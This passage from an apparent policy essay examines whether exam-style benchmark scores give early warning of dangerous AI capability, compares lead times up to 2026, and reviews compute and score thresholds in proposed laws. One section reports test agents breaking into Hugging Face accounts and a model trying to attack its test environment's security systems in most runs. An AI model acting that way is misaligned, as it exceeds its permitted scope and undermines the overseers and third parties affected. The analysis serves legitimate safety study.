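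They then compared each model's capability, *C*, with its time horizon, the length of the longest tasks it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. A single exam of graduate-level science questions accounted for 75%, and the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. These figures partly reflect the fact that newer models tend to be better at everything, but they are evidence against the claim that exams don't measure anything relevant to long autonomous work.

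The bigger problem is that exam scores compress the differences between models. Ho and colleagues' formula multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69, or about 40, for each unit of capability. They put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so GPT-5 should manage tasks about 48 times as long. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1 on this scale, which gives predicted scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. A gap of ten points on a language test therefore corresponds to the gap between a five-minute task and a four-hour one. Near the top of the test, a rise from 89% to 91% would more than double the length of task a model could handle, and a test with a few hundred questions can't reliably detect so small a rise.

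Language tests might miss some dangerous systems. Epoch AI mentions AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A program that designs toxic molecules could likewise work only with chemical structures and be unable to read an MMLU question. People would have to do the planning and laboratory work, but the program could still help them even if it scored zero on every language test. A low score is therefore reassuring only for general-purpose systems. A threshold for narrow systems would need some other measurement.

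### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Correlations show which abilities have risen together so far, but not which ones must come first. In *Artificial Canaries* (2024, first published in 2021), Cremer and Whittlestone propose asking experts directly which abilities must come first. Their method starts with a specific event that people want to be warned about, and has three steps.

First, they collect milestones on the way to the event by asking experts about their daily work. A machine-learning researcher can describe what current methods fail at, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines seem to lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone, something AI would have to achieve. Next, the experts draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many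 outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples is automated social media accounts that manipulate voters. People who run online campaigns might explain that targets stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Better language ability would then be a bottleneck, and language experts could work out which skills to watch. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that one might be sentiment analysis, the ability to tell what feelings a text expresses. A language test makes sense as a warning here because the map shows how language ability leads to the harm. For an attack on a power grid, the map might have few arrows from language and many from programming.

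Their other example concerns AI that matches an average adult at the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Starting from interviews with 25 experts, they arrived at three canaries:

- forming abstract representations whose parts the system can separate and recombine
- flexible memory, which lets a system store knowledge and reuse it in new situations
- reasoning about things it can't see, such as other people's intentions

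None of these is a score on a language exam, although Cremer and Whittlestone thought that the first would help a system learn grammar.

A map is more useful than a list of canaries like Etzioni's because it gives a reason for each canary. Someone who doubts that flexible memory matters can point to the arrow they think is wrong, and researchers can check that link as AI develops. A map can also show a second route to the same danger, and a canary on the first route may never give a warning if AI develops along the second.

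The method still relies heavily on judgment. People have to choose the event, decide who counts as an expert and settle how many arrows make a milestone important. They also have to decide what test result would show that a system has flexible memory, which brings back all the problems of defining a score. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map in their second example themselves, and call it "far from definitive". They acknowledge that mapping the route to advanced AI could also help developers get there sooner. The method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows, but the arrows, which give the order of milestones, don't show how much time separates them. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that in some cases progress after a canary could be very rapid.

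### Is there time to prepare?

In a point-by-point reply to Etzioni in 2020, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he thought the delay was the weakest part of the argument. He agreed that if AI could do everything a doctor does, or set its own learning problems, human-level AI would probably be close, so he argued that people should start preparing earlier. Etzioni expected "ample time" after a canary collapsed to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Kokotajlo replied that preparation was difficult and could take many years.

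Etzioni and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it seems. Etzioni had rejected the Turing test as a warning sign because it would give no lead time, and Kokotajlo applied the same reasoning to the other signs. If safeguards take five years to develop and a warning sign appears three years before the danger, people who wait for the sign before starting work will finish the safeguards two years late. Kokotajlo compared this to funding a disease-control agency only after a local outbreak has begun.

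Etzioni also argued against preparing before there are any warning signs. He thought that planning for very unlikely disasters because they would be so terrible could justify almost anything, including precautions that contradict each other. Kokotajlo answered that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was small but still much higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against. Warning signs can't settle this disagreement about probabilities, because the question is what to do before any appear.

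Warning signs are still useful despite Kokotajlo's reply. Some work, such as basic research on controlling AI, takes so long that it should begin without waiting for one. Other measures, such as halting a training run, are quick but expensive, so it makes sense to wait for a sign before taking them. The third premise is therefore true of only some responses.

Ho and colleagues' scale allows a rough estimate of the delay between threshold and danger. They found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.67. If a danger lay one unit above the threshold, slightly less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it would arrive one and a half to just over two years later. That could be enough time to install existing safeguards, but probably not to invent new ones. However, nobody knows how far above a given threshold a particular danger lies, and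 faster progress would shorten the delay. Lead times measured since then are better evidence than this calculation.

### Can people read the signal?

People who judge AI by the products they use at home can miss even a good signal until the technology reaches those products. Etzioni's article about asking Alexa his trophy question appeared three months after a language model had answered 90% of such questions correctly. Millions of people could talk to Alexa, while the better system existed mainly in a research paper.

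Etzioni could fairly have answered that his canary was a real conversation, not a score on 273 sentences, and that no machine could hold one in early 2020. But he hadn't said how long the conversation should be, who should judge it or what would count as success. Five years later, GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test, which by Etzioni's reasoning would show that human-level AI had arrived.

When a machine passes a test of some ability, observers can conclude either that the machine has the ability or that the test measures it poorly. Kocijan and colleagues drew the second conclusion about the Winograd schemas, with good reasons. But if observers always draw it, no result will count as a warning. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what they will conclude from each possible result, though that doesn't ensure anyone will act on the conclusion.

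## What followed when AI reached human level on these tests

Language models reached the human baseline on four well-known tests between 2019 and 2024. In 2025, their developers began to report that they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities, and in 2026 they found some. The dates show how much warning the scores would have given in this one case.

### When models reached the human baselines

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, came out in 2018. It has nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, followed a year later. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. Testers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from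 nearly 1,000 experts, and its organizers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer.

| Test | Human baseline | Model score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 87.1 (non-experts) | 88.4 (XLNet) | By early July 2019 |
| MMLU | 34.5% (online workers) | 43.9% (GPT-3) | September 2020 |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 (mostly online workers) | 90.3 (DeBERTa) | By March 2021 |
| MMLU | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | 90.04% (Gemini Ultra) | December 2023 |
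| GPQA Diamond | Just under 70% (experts with PhDs) | 77.3% (o1) | September 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | No standard baseline | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) | 2026 |

The system that passed the GLUE baseline was no master of English. As Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, report, it beat people on the average of the nine tasks but on only four of them individually. On extra sentence pairs that tested particular features of language, models scored 0.42 and people 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models did worse than chance on sentences with "or", where a reader has to see, for example, that "Ann is in Paris or Rome" doesn't mean that she is in Paris. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) contains a similar caution about SuperGLUE, that a higher average doesn't mean a higher score on every task. The lead there was half a point, which means little given the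 small human samples that Tedeschi and colleagues criticized in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, just above PauseAI's threshold. Nine months later, Gemini Ultra passed the expert estimate by a quarter of a point. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the model, it scored highest when testers had it reason in writing before answering and took its uncertainty into account. A regulator who allowed only one answer per question might have waited longer. In September 2024, GPT-4o still scored 88.0% that way, while o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, scored 92.3%. The choice of prompting rule could therefore have delayed the date at which a model passed the expert estimate by as much as nine months.

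These scores also arrived sooner than forecasters expected. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) cites an expert forecast from 2021 that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla, the model introduced in the paper, scored 67.6% in March 2022, 15 months before that date. GPT-4 exceeded the forecast by 23 points in March 2023. A government that chose 86% as its threshold in 2021 would have had less than two years to prepare before a model reached it.

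Like MMLU, GPQA has a low human baseline and a high one. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a score of 34% for skilled people from other fields, who had web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later recognized as flawed. According to the website Human Progress, experts recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70% on GPQA Diamond. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o scored 50.6%, below all three expert figures, and o1 scored 77.3%, above all three. The choice of expert baseline therefore doesn't change the date when OpenAI's models passed the experts.

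GPQA is now close to saturation, but safeguards have made its scores harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions because the answers might help someone make a weapon. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a combined score of 93.18% when the testing company Vals AI let an older Claude model answer the refused questions. The score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The first score is more than 20 points above that of OpenAI's experts, and the second is 14 points below it. If a regulator counted refusals as wrong answers, safeguards that a developer added because it considered a model dangerous could make that model appear to be below human level.

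Models still have room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, report that o1 scored 8% in early 2025 and that the leading score had reached 38.3% by January 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. "Human level" has no obvious meaning on this exam because no one is an expert in all its subjects, which include the ancient Palmyrene script and hummingbird tendons. Anyone using the exam as a warning would therefore have to choose a threshold score.

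### When developers stopped ruling out danger

Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company hasn't yet shown that the model is far enough below it. In February 2025 the company decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In May it applied them for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

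OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On July 17, 2025, it gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system met the definition. That summer, Google also said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached an early-warning threshold for help with biological weapons, as The Decoder reported.

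OpenAI then treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5. According to Fortune (2026), the company again lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could fully automate attacks. Two months later, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could on its own find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

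OpenAI's highest rating, "Critical", covers models that can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the definition, whereas it had given the earlier High ratings as a precaution. In one test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

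By then, agents had also caused real trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had gotten into four accounts on four public services.

### From eight months to seven years

The lead time from GPT-4's MMLU score to Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 is 26 months. Other choices of test, baseline and danger give very different figures. This table shows the months from each threshold (rows) to each later event (columns):

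| Threshold reached | Weapons help not ruled out, May 2025 | "High" for hacking, February 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | "Critical" for hacking, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, July 2019 | 70 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| MMLU, online workers, September 2020 | 56 | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| SuperGLUE, March 2021 | 50 | 59 | 64 | 66 |
| MMLU, PauseAI's 86%, March 2023 | 26 | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| MMLU, expert estimate, December 2023 | 17 | 26 | 31 | 33 |
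| GPQA Diamond, September 2024 | 8 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The lead time depends as much on the human baseline as on the test. On MMLU, using experts instead of online workers as the baseline cuts the lead time before Anthropic's decision from 56 months to 17. The lead time also depends on which danger is counted. GPT-4's score in March 2023 came a little over two years before the first announcement about weapons, but three and a half years before OpenAI found Critical hacking ability. If "danger" means a mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help, the lead time from GPT-4's score is at least 45 months, because no such attack is publicly known as of December 2026.

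Some tests would have given almost no warning. Etzioni rejected the Turing test in 2020 because he expected AI to pass it too late for it to serve as a warning, and Jones and Bergen published GPT-4.5's passing result only about two months before Anthropic's decision. A threshold of 40% on Humanity's Last Exam would not have been reached before the announcements about biological weapons, since the leading score was still 38.3% half a year after them.

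The 26-month figure is close to the upper end of the estimate from Ho and colleagues' capability scale, which gave one and a half to just over two years for a danger one unit above the threshold. This match is weak confirmation at best, because the one-unit distance was an assumption.

Developers' own tests for dangerous abilities gave much less warning, but they identified the specific danger. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it anticipated that it might soon need stricter safeguards, which it applied three months later. OpenAI described its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025, about a month before the ChatGPT agent rating. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI said that it expected models to reach High for cybersecurity in the near future, and one did less than three months later. A government could have used exam scores in 2023 as a reason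 to start hiring people who understand biological weapons and computer security, but a developer couldn't have used them to determine which model needed a filter.

### Did the warning work?

Supporters of exam thresholds can point out that models reached every threshold in the table before any of the announcements about weapons or hacking. A developer that began work on safeguards when Gemini Ultra matched the expert estimate would have had 17 months before May 2025, probably enough to build the ones Anthropic used then. These included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block answers about weapons.

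The history also counts against the view that exam scores measure only skill at exams. Riemer and Peter argued in January 2026 that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam meant only that models had gotten better at that kind of question. Over the next eight months, Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI found Critical capability in another. Better exam scores may not have caused any of this, but they rose while models were becoming more dangerous.

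However, a rule to start worrying on January 1, 2023 would have given the same warning. Almost everything about AI was growing in these years, including the number of users and the computation used in training, so a threshold on any of these quantities could also have been crossed before May 2025. Showing that exam scores are a better indicator than the date would require cases where the two lead to different predictions, such as an old model with high scores or a new one with low scores.

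The thresholds would also have triggered warnings about models in which nobody found such dangers. At least five models scored above 86% on MMLU before May 2025: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. OpenAI and Google released all five without reporting capabilities like those of 2025 and 2026. Whether these warnings would have been false alarms depends on the response. GPT-4's score came at about the right time to start a two-year effort to develop better safeguards. But if the response was to halt training, as PauseAI proposed, the halt would have begun more than two years before any of these developers said it couldn't rule out catastrophic misuse.

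The scores were least useful for predicting which danger would come. o1 passed the expert baseline on GPQA Diamond overall, scoring 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Based on those scores, physics would have seemed the most worrying subject. Eight months later, the concern that led to new safeguards was mainly about biology, where o1 had scored slightly below the experts' overall average.

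Exams also could not have predicted that an agent would break into another company during a test, because that depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. An ability test would rank Astra as more dangerous, but on this evidence it was less likely to cause that kind of incident.

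### The limits of one history

The 24 figures in the lead-time table all describe the same few years of one technology, so they are not independent evidence. The models that passed these tests came from a small group of companies using similar methods with more and more computation. If progress speeds up, or if developers start putting much more work into one dangerous ability than into general knowledge, past lead times will be a poor guide to future ones.

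The dates also depend on when companies decided to announce something. OpenAI first published its rating system in December 2023, so it couldn't have rated any earlier model High. Precaution makes the dates earlier. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them, so the true lead time to that capability may be longer than 26 months. Commercial interest could make the dates later, since a developer that reports a dangerous capability has to pay for safeguards and may lose sales. A list of official threshold crossings would also omit one of the most important decisions of 2026, Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview, because the company's policy didn't require it.

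Safeguards make it even harder to tell whether the warnings were correct. If nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon, that may be because the filters stopped people who tried, or because the model could never have helped them enough. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't remove the safeguards to find out.

The most important missing evidence is a comparison group of models that reached expert-level exam scores and then went years without becoming dangerous. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had high general scores but was weak at hacking, looked like a possible first example in July 2026. Within three months, however, Moonshot had released a successor that was far better at hacking.

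## Test scores in proposed laws and treaties

A few months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a new advocacy group in Washington called the Center for AI Policy proposed requiring developers of "frontier AI" to get a government license. A model would count as frontier AI if it met any of several criteria, including a score of 70% on MMLU. Other criteria were based on the model's number of parameters, its training cost and the amount of text in its training data.

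The 70% figure is twice what online workers scored on MMLU and 20 points below the estimate for experts, so it doesn't correspond to human level in either sense. Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director, explained that it was based on Llama 2, a model Meta had made available for anyone to download. Llama 2 scored 68.9%, the best result among such open models. Larsen saw little point in licensing anything weaker, since anyone refused a license could just use Llama 2. He thought people could plausibly turn models above that level into something dangerous.

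Critics answered that people had already fine-tuned Llama 2 (trained it further) into dozens of versions that scored above 70%, none of them anywhere near dangerous. Larsen agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. He said the threshold was a legal definition, set well below the level of danger so that the licensing authority would have power over any model that might prove catastrophic. Models that were clearly safe could use a fast-track exemption.

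That is a fair answer to the complaint that the models were harmless, since an authority can have good reason to inspect something before it causes harm. But the critics also objected to the workload. A search of Hugging Face found more than 3,000 models with "Llama 2" in their names. An authority with thousands of applications might examine each one, delaying harmless projects until people wanted the authority abolished, or it might approve them all without looking. The fast track would help only if officials could tell quickly which models were safe, and they couldn't tell that from the score.

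The 70% threshold was also too low by Larsen's own reasoning. Larsen saw no point in licensing models that are no better than what anyone can download, which implies a threshold above the best downloadable model, and the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 had already passed 70%. The threshold would also have to rise every time someone released a better downloadable model. Larsen acknowledged that newer open models would probably appear before any law passed, and that the group could then raise the threshold.

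The MMLU criterion may not have mattered much, because a model that met any one of the proposal's criteria counted as frontier AI. Llama 2 scored just below 70% on MMLU, but it qualified because Meta had trained it on more than a trillion word fragments. Critics pointed out that nearly every language model released in the previous six months also met this data criterion. Larsen removed it in response and said that the group would exempt existing open models.

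### From a test score to a billion dollars

The Center for AI Policy kept revising its criteria. In October 2023, it still wanted to require a license for any system that passed any of its thresholds, but *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) added that the thresholds must adapt as training methods become more efficient. The group argued that the capability a developer gets from its computation matters as well as the amount of computation.

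In April 2024, it published a full model bill that used test scores differently. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi, the bill sorted AI systems into tiers, at first mainly by computation. A system trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would face no restrictions. Above that, the developer would have to register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to report it and stop training. The system would then be "high-concern", and the developer would need separate permits for its hardware, for training the model, for possessing its parameters and for releasing it.

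Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the bill used computation to determine which projects officials would watch from the start, and monthly tests to show how each one was developing. But it still required developers to include a model's final benchmark scores when they registered a plan, before training had begun, which Zvi thought odd. Monthly tests could come too late in a short training run, since a six-week run would have only one before it ended. A test in the middle of training may also understate what the model can do, because developers usually improve its answers afterward with human feedback and better prompts.

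The bill also required the new agency to review the high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate. Zvi objected that officials should also be able to relax a threshold that no longer made sense. That power would soon have mattered for a fixed score of 80%, because GPT-4 was already above 80% on MMLU when the group published the bill, and weaker, cheaper models tend to reach the same score within a few years.

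The group's next model law, from April 2025, based coverage mainly on spending. It exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as developers of narrow AI with limited uses. Other developers would need independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards were adequate before getting a permit to release an AI model. The Center for AI Policy (2025) explained the exemption only in general terms, saying that it wanted to regulate the most powerful systems while letting innovation continue, and called the result a "targeted scope".

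The change answers the objections of 2023. People who fine-tune Llama models at home don't spend $1 billion, and an agency could handle the few companies that do. But a spending threshold doesn't measure what a model can do, and developers can stay below it more easily as training gets cheaper. PauseAI's treaty proposal warns that people may one day be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars. In two years, the Center for AI Policy replaced a proposed rule that would have covered thousands of harmless models with one that could miss a dangerous model trained cheaply, and Congress enacted neither.

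### How PauseAI arrived at 86%

PauseAI also based its threshold on a model. In October 2024, it wanted to forbid training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or was expected by its developer or someone else to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

The last criterion would have been hard to apply. A new model might be better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at law, and the proposal didn't include a way to weigh one against the other. In February 2025, PauseAI replaced this criterion with an expected score of more than 86% on MMLU. It gave no reason for the figure, but GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, so the new criterion seems to restate the comparison with GPT-4 as a number.

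A number is easier to check, but this one changed what the rule covered. GPT-4 itself would be above the threshold, though by less than the 0.6-point margin of error on its score. A model far better than GPT-4 at hacking could be below it if its exam scores were slightly worse. By February 2025, OpenAI and Google had released several models that scored higher than 86%, so the treaty would have forbidden companies to train new models as good as the ones they were already selling. That may be what PauseAI wanted, since it was campaigning for a halt, but the threshold couldn't have served as an advance warning.

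Because the ban applies to training models "expected" to score above the limit, somebody has to predict the score before the model exists. A developer could base the prediction on smaller, similarly trained models, but it would have a strong reason to predict a score below the limit, such as 85%. Most of the methods that PauseAI lists for catching violators, such as tracking chips, monitoring energy use and inspecting data centers, can detect a large training run but not the score its developer expects. PauseAI also mentions inspecting developers and rewarding whistleblowers, which would be more likely to uncover that score.

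As in the Center for AI Policy's list, any one criterion is enough. The MMLU criterion therefore makes a difference only for models with fewer than 10¹² parameters and less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training that would still score above 86%. On paper, it covers small, efficient models that a threshold on computation misses, but it is hard to enforce because these models are the hardest to find by looking for big data centers. PauseAI's proposal would also require an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters, and PauseAI warned against relying fully on tests of models.

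Other draft treaties do not use test scores. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has two thresholds, both based on computing power. Countries would agree not to develop any system above the higher one, the Moratorium Threshold, and to regulate systems above the lower one, the Danger Threshold. No government has adopted this treaty or PauseAI's.

### Benchmarks without a fixed score

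Some legal texts refer to a model's performance without setting a score. To count as a "dual-use foundation model" under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", or be easy to modify so that it did, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. This definition is much closer to the danger itself than an exam score is, but a developer couldn't tell from it whether its model qualified. In practice, reporting depended on a second definition, which set a computation threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

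An early version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to do about as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with that much computation. This second criterion was meant to include efficient models, such as one that reached the same performance with a tenth of the computation.

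While SB 1047 was under debate, there was no 10²⁶-FLOP model to compare with. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, released in February 2025, five months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A developer would have had to guess how such a model would score, then decide whether its own model came close. Two honest developers could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Legislators dropped the comparison before the veto. In addition to the 10²⁶ FLOP, they required a training cost above $100 million, which a company's accountants could check.

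One major enacted law, the EU AI Act, does mention benchmarks. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's text of *Article 51* lists two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", as judged with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

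For its own decisions, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include results on benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities and, as *Recital 111* summarizes, the number of users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Neither the article nor the annex names a benchmark, sets a score or requires anyone to compare the model with people. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

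A developer can also use test results to get out of the category. Maldonado notes that a developer whose model used more than 10²⁵ FLOP can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Benchmark scores are an obvious way to show this. Because low scores help the developer here, an official who wants to rely on them would need to rerun the tests with the best prompts available.

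*AI Worker Protection*, a proposed California ballot initiative published by the state's Attorney General, comes closest to basing a threshold on human exams. It would have a commission define a "Frontier Capability Threshold". The commission would have to consider the level at which AI can substitute for people's mental work across the professions, based on AI's performance on professional licensing exams, standardized professional tasks or an equivalent measure. It would also consider how long AI can work on its own and whether it can carry out plans with many steps.

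Licensing exams make more sense here than in PauseAI's treaty, because the initiative is partly about job losses. A state already uses the bar exam to decide who may work as a lawyer. The initiative leaves the threshold to the commission, and the dispute over GPT-4's percentile on that exam shows how much the commission would have to settle before a result could count. Passing the exam also didn't make GPT-4 a substitute for a lawyer.

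### Why lawmakers chose computation

By 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws for frontier models that used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes computation as the most common way for laws to define frontier models.

Training compute has several practical advantages over a test score. Developers know the planned amount before training and outsiders can check it, so the rules can apply from the start, when the plan is still easy to change. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, so a high threshold leaves out the small companies, universities and individual researchers that critics of the 70% rule had wanted to exempt.

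Computation is also harder to manipulate than exam scores. A developer can lower a model's score just by using a worse prompt or having the model refuse some of the questions, but to lower the measured amount of computation, the developer has to train the model less, find a more efficient method or hide how it used its chips.

A developer can also try to change which computation counts toward a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes guidelines that count only a model's end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches (training whose results the developer didn't keep). Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on its final model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on versions it abandons. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is over California's threshold, but the final model alone is under it. *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the language model developer Cohere, warns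 that developers might work on staying below the threshold instead of reducing the risks. A law can fix much of this by stating what to count, but no definition can make a developer try its hardest on a test it wants its model to fail.

The specific numbers have less justification than the choice of measure. Maldonado finds "no strong technical basis" for them. The 10²⁶ figure first appeared in Biden's executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, and the states then copied it from one another. New York's law originally had its own $100 million cost condition, but the legislature replaced it with California's wording in March 2026. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶, or at the 70% and 86% thresholds.

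A threshold that might include harmless models is easier to defend when crossing it has mild consequences. Under California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, a developer that passes only the computation threshold must publish a fairly general transparency report, according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't prescribe what safety standards it should contain. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas PauseAI's treaty would have stopped the model's training.

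These laws probably passed more because their consequences were mild than because they used computation as the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules, observes that the strictest approaches won little support while more moderate ones became law. SB 1047 was vetoed even though it used the same 10²⁶ figure as SB 53.

### When less computation is enough

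The main objection to computation thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶ / 2⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁴, in four years. A model with the same capabilities, including any dangerous ones, would then fall below both the EU's threshold and California's.

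Developers can also avoid most of the training by starting from an already capable model. In distillation, they train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models use much of their computation when answering questions, which a threshold on training doesn't count. As a result, two models with the same abilities can face different rules.

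A fixed threshold can also become too broad as developers train bigger models. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the best models of their day. A law meant to cover a handful of systems would then cover hundreds, and it could still miss some of the more worrying ones.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk and expect its connection with risk to weaken gradually. They recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. On this view, the efficiency objection is a reason to update the threshold and add other measures rather than abandon it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, took a similar view during the debate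 over SB 1047. He told SecurityWeek it was a legitimate criticism that the thresholds don't capture exactly what people want them to, but thought some opponents were using it to avoid any regulation at all. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided on what role computation should play, and the survey also notes that limited testing methods make capability thresholds hard to set and check.

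The laws allow for updates. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, and Recital 111 calls for adding benchmarks to it. California's process is slower because the legislature would have to make any changes. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the state's plans, concludes that some threshold is necessary but that any threshold will eventually become obsolete.

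A benchmark could identify some models that a computation threshold would miss, because a distilled model that needed little training can still score 90% on an exam. The test would have to come after training, which is too late to prevent the model from existing but early enough to affect its release. The early version of SB 1047 was an attempt to cover such models, and the EU could still do so through its power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

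American lawmakers have mostly tried a different fix, which is to base the rules on company size. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues that regulation should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. SB 53's revenue condition partly does this, and the draft text of *The Frontier Act* (2026) counts fine-tuning, security and evaluation, as well as training, as part of a developer's AI spending. Under this approach, a large company can't escape the rules by making one model more efficient, but a small company can still escape them if it distills a dangerous model from someone else's. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments also removed that provision.

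## Choosing a threshold: the costs of sounding too early and too late

The 70% and 86% thresholds on MMLU and the 10²⁶ FLOP line were set without estimating how likely danger is or how long a response would take. A better method is to start with the harm that would result from warning too early or too late, then work out how much evidence of danger a high score provides and how early the warning has to come. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

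### How likely danger has to be

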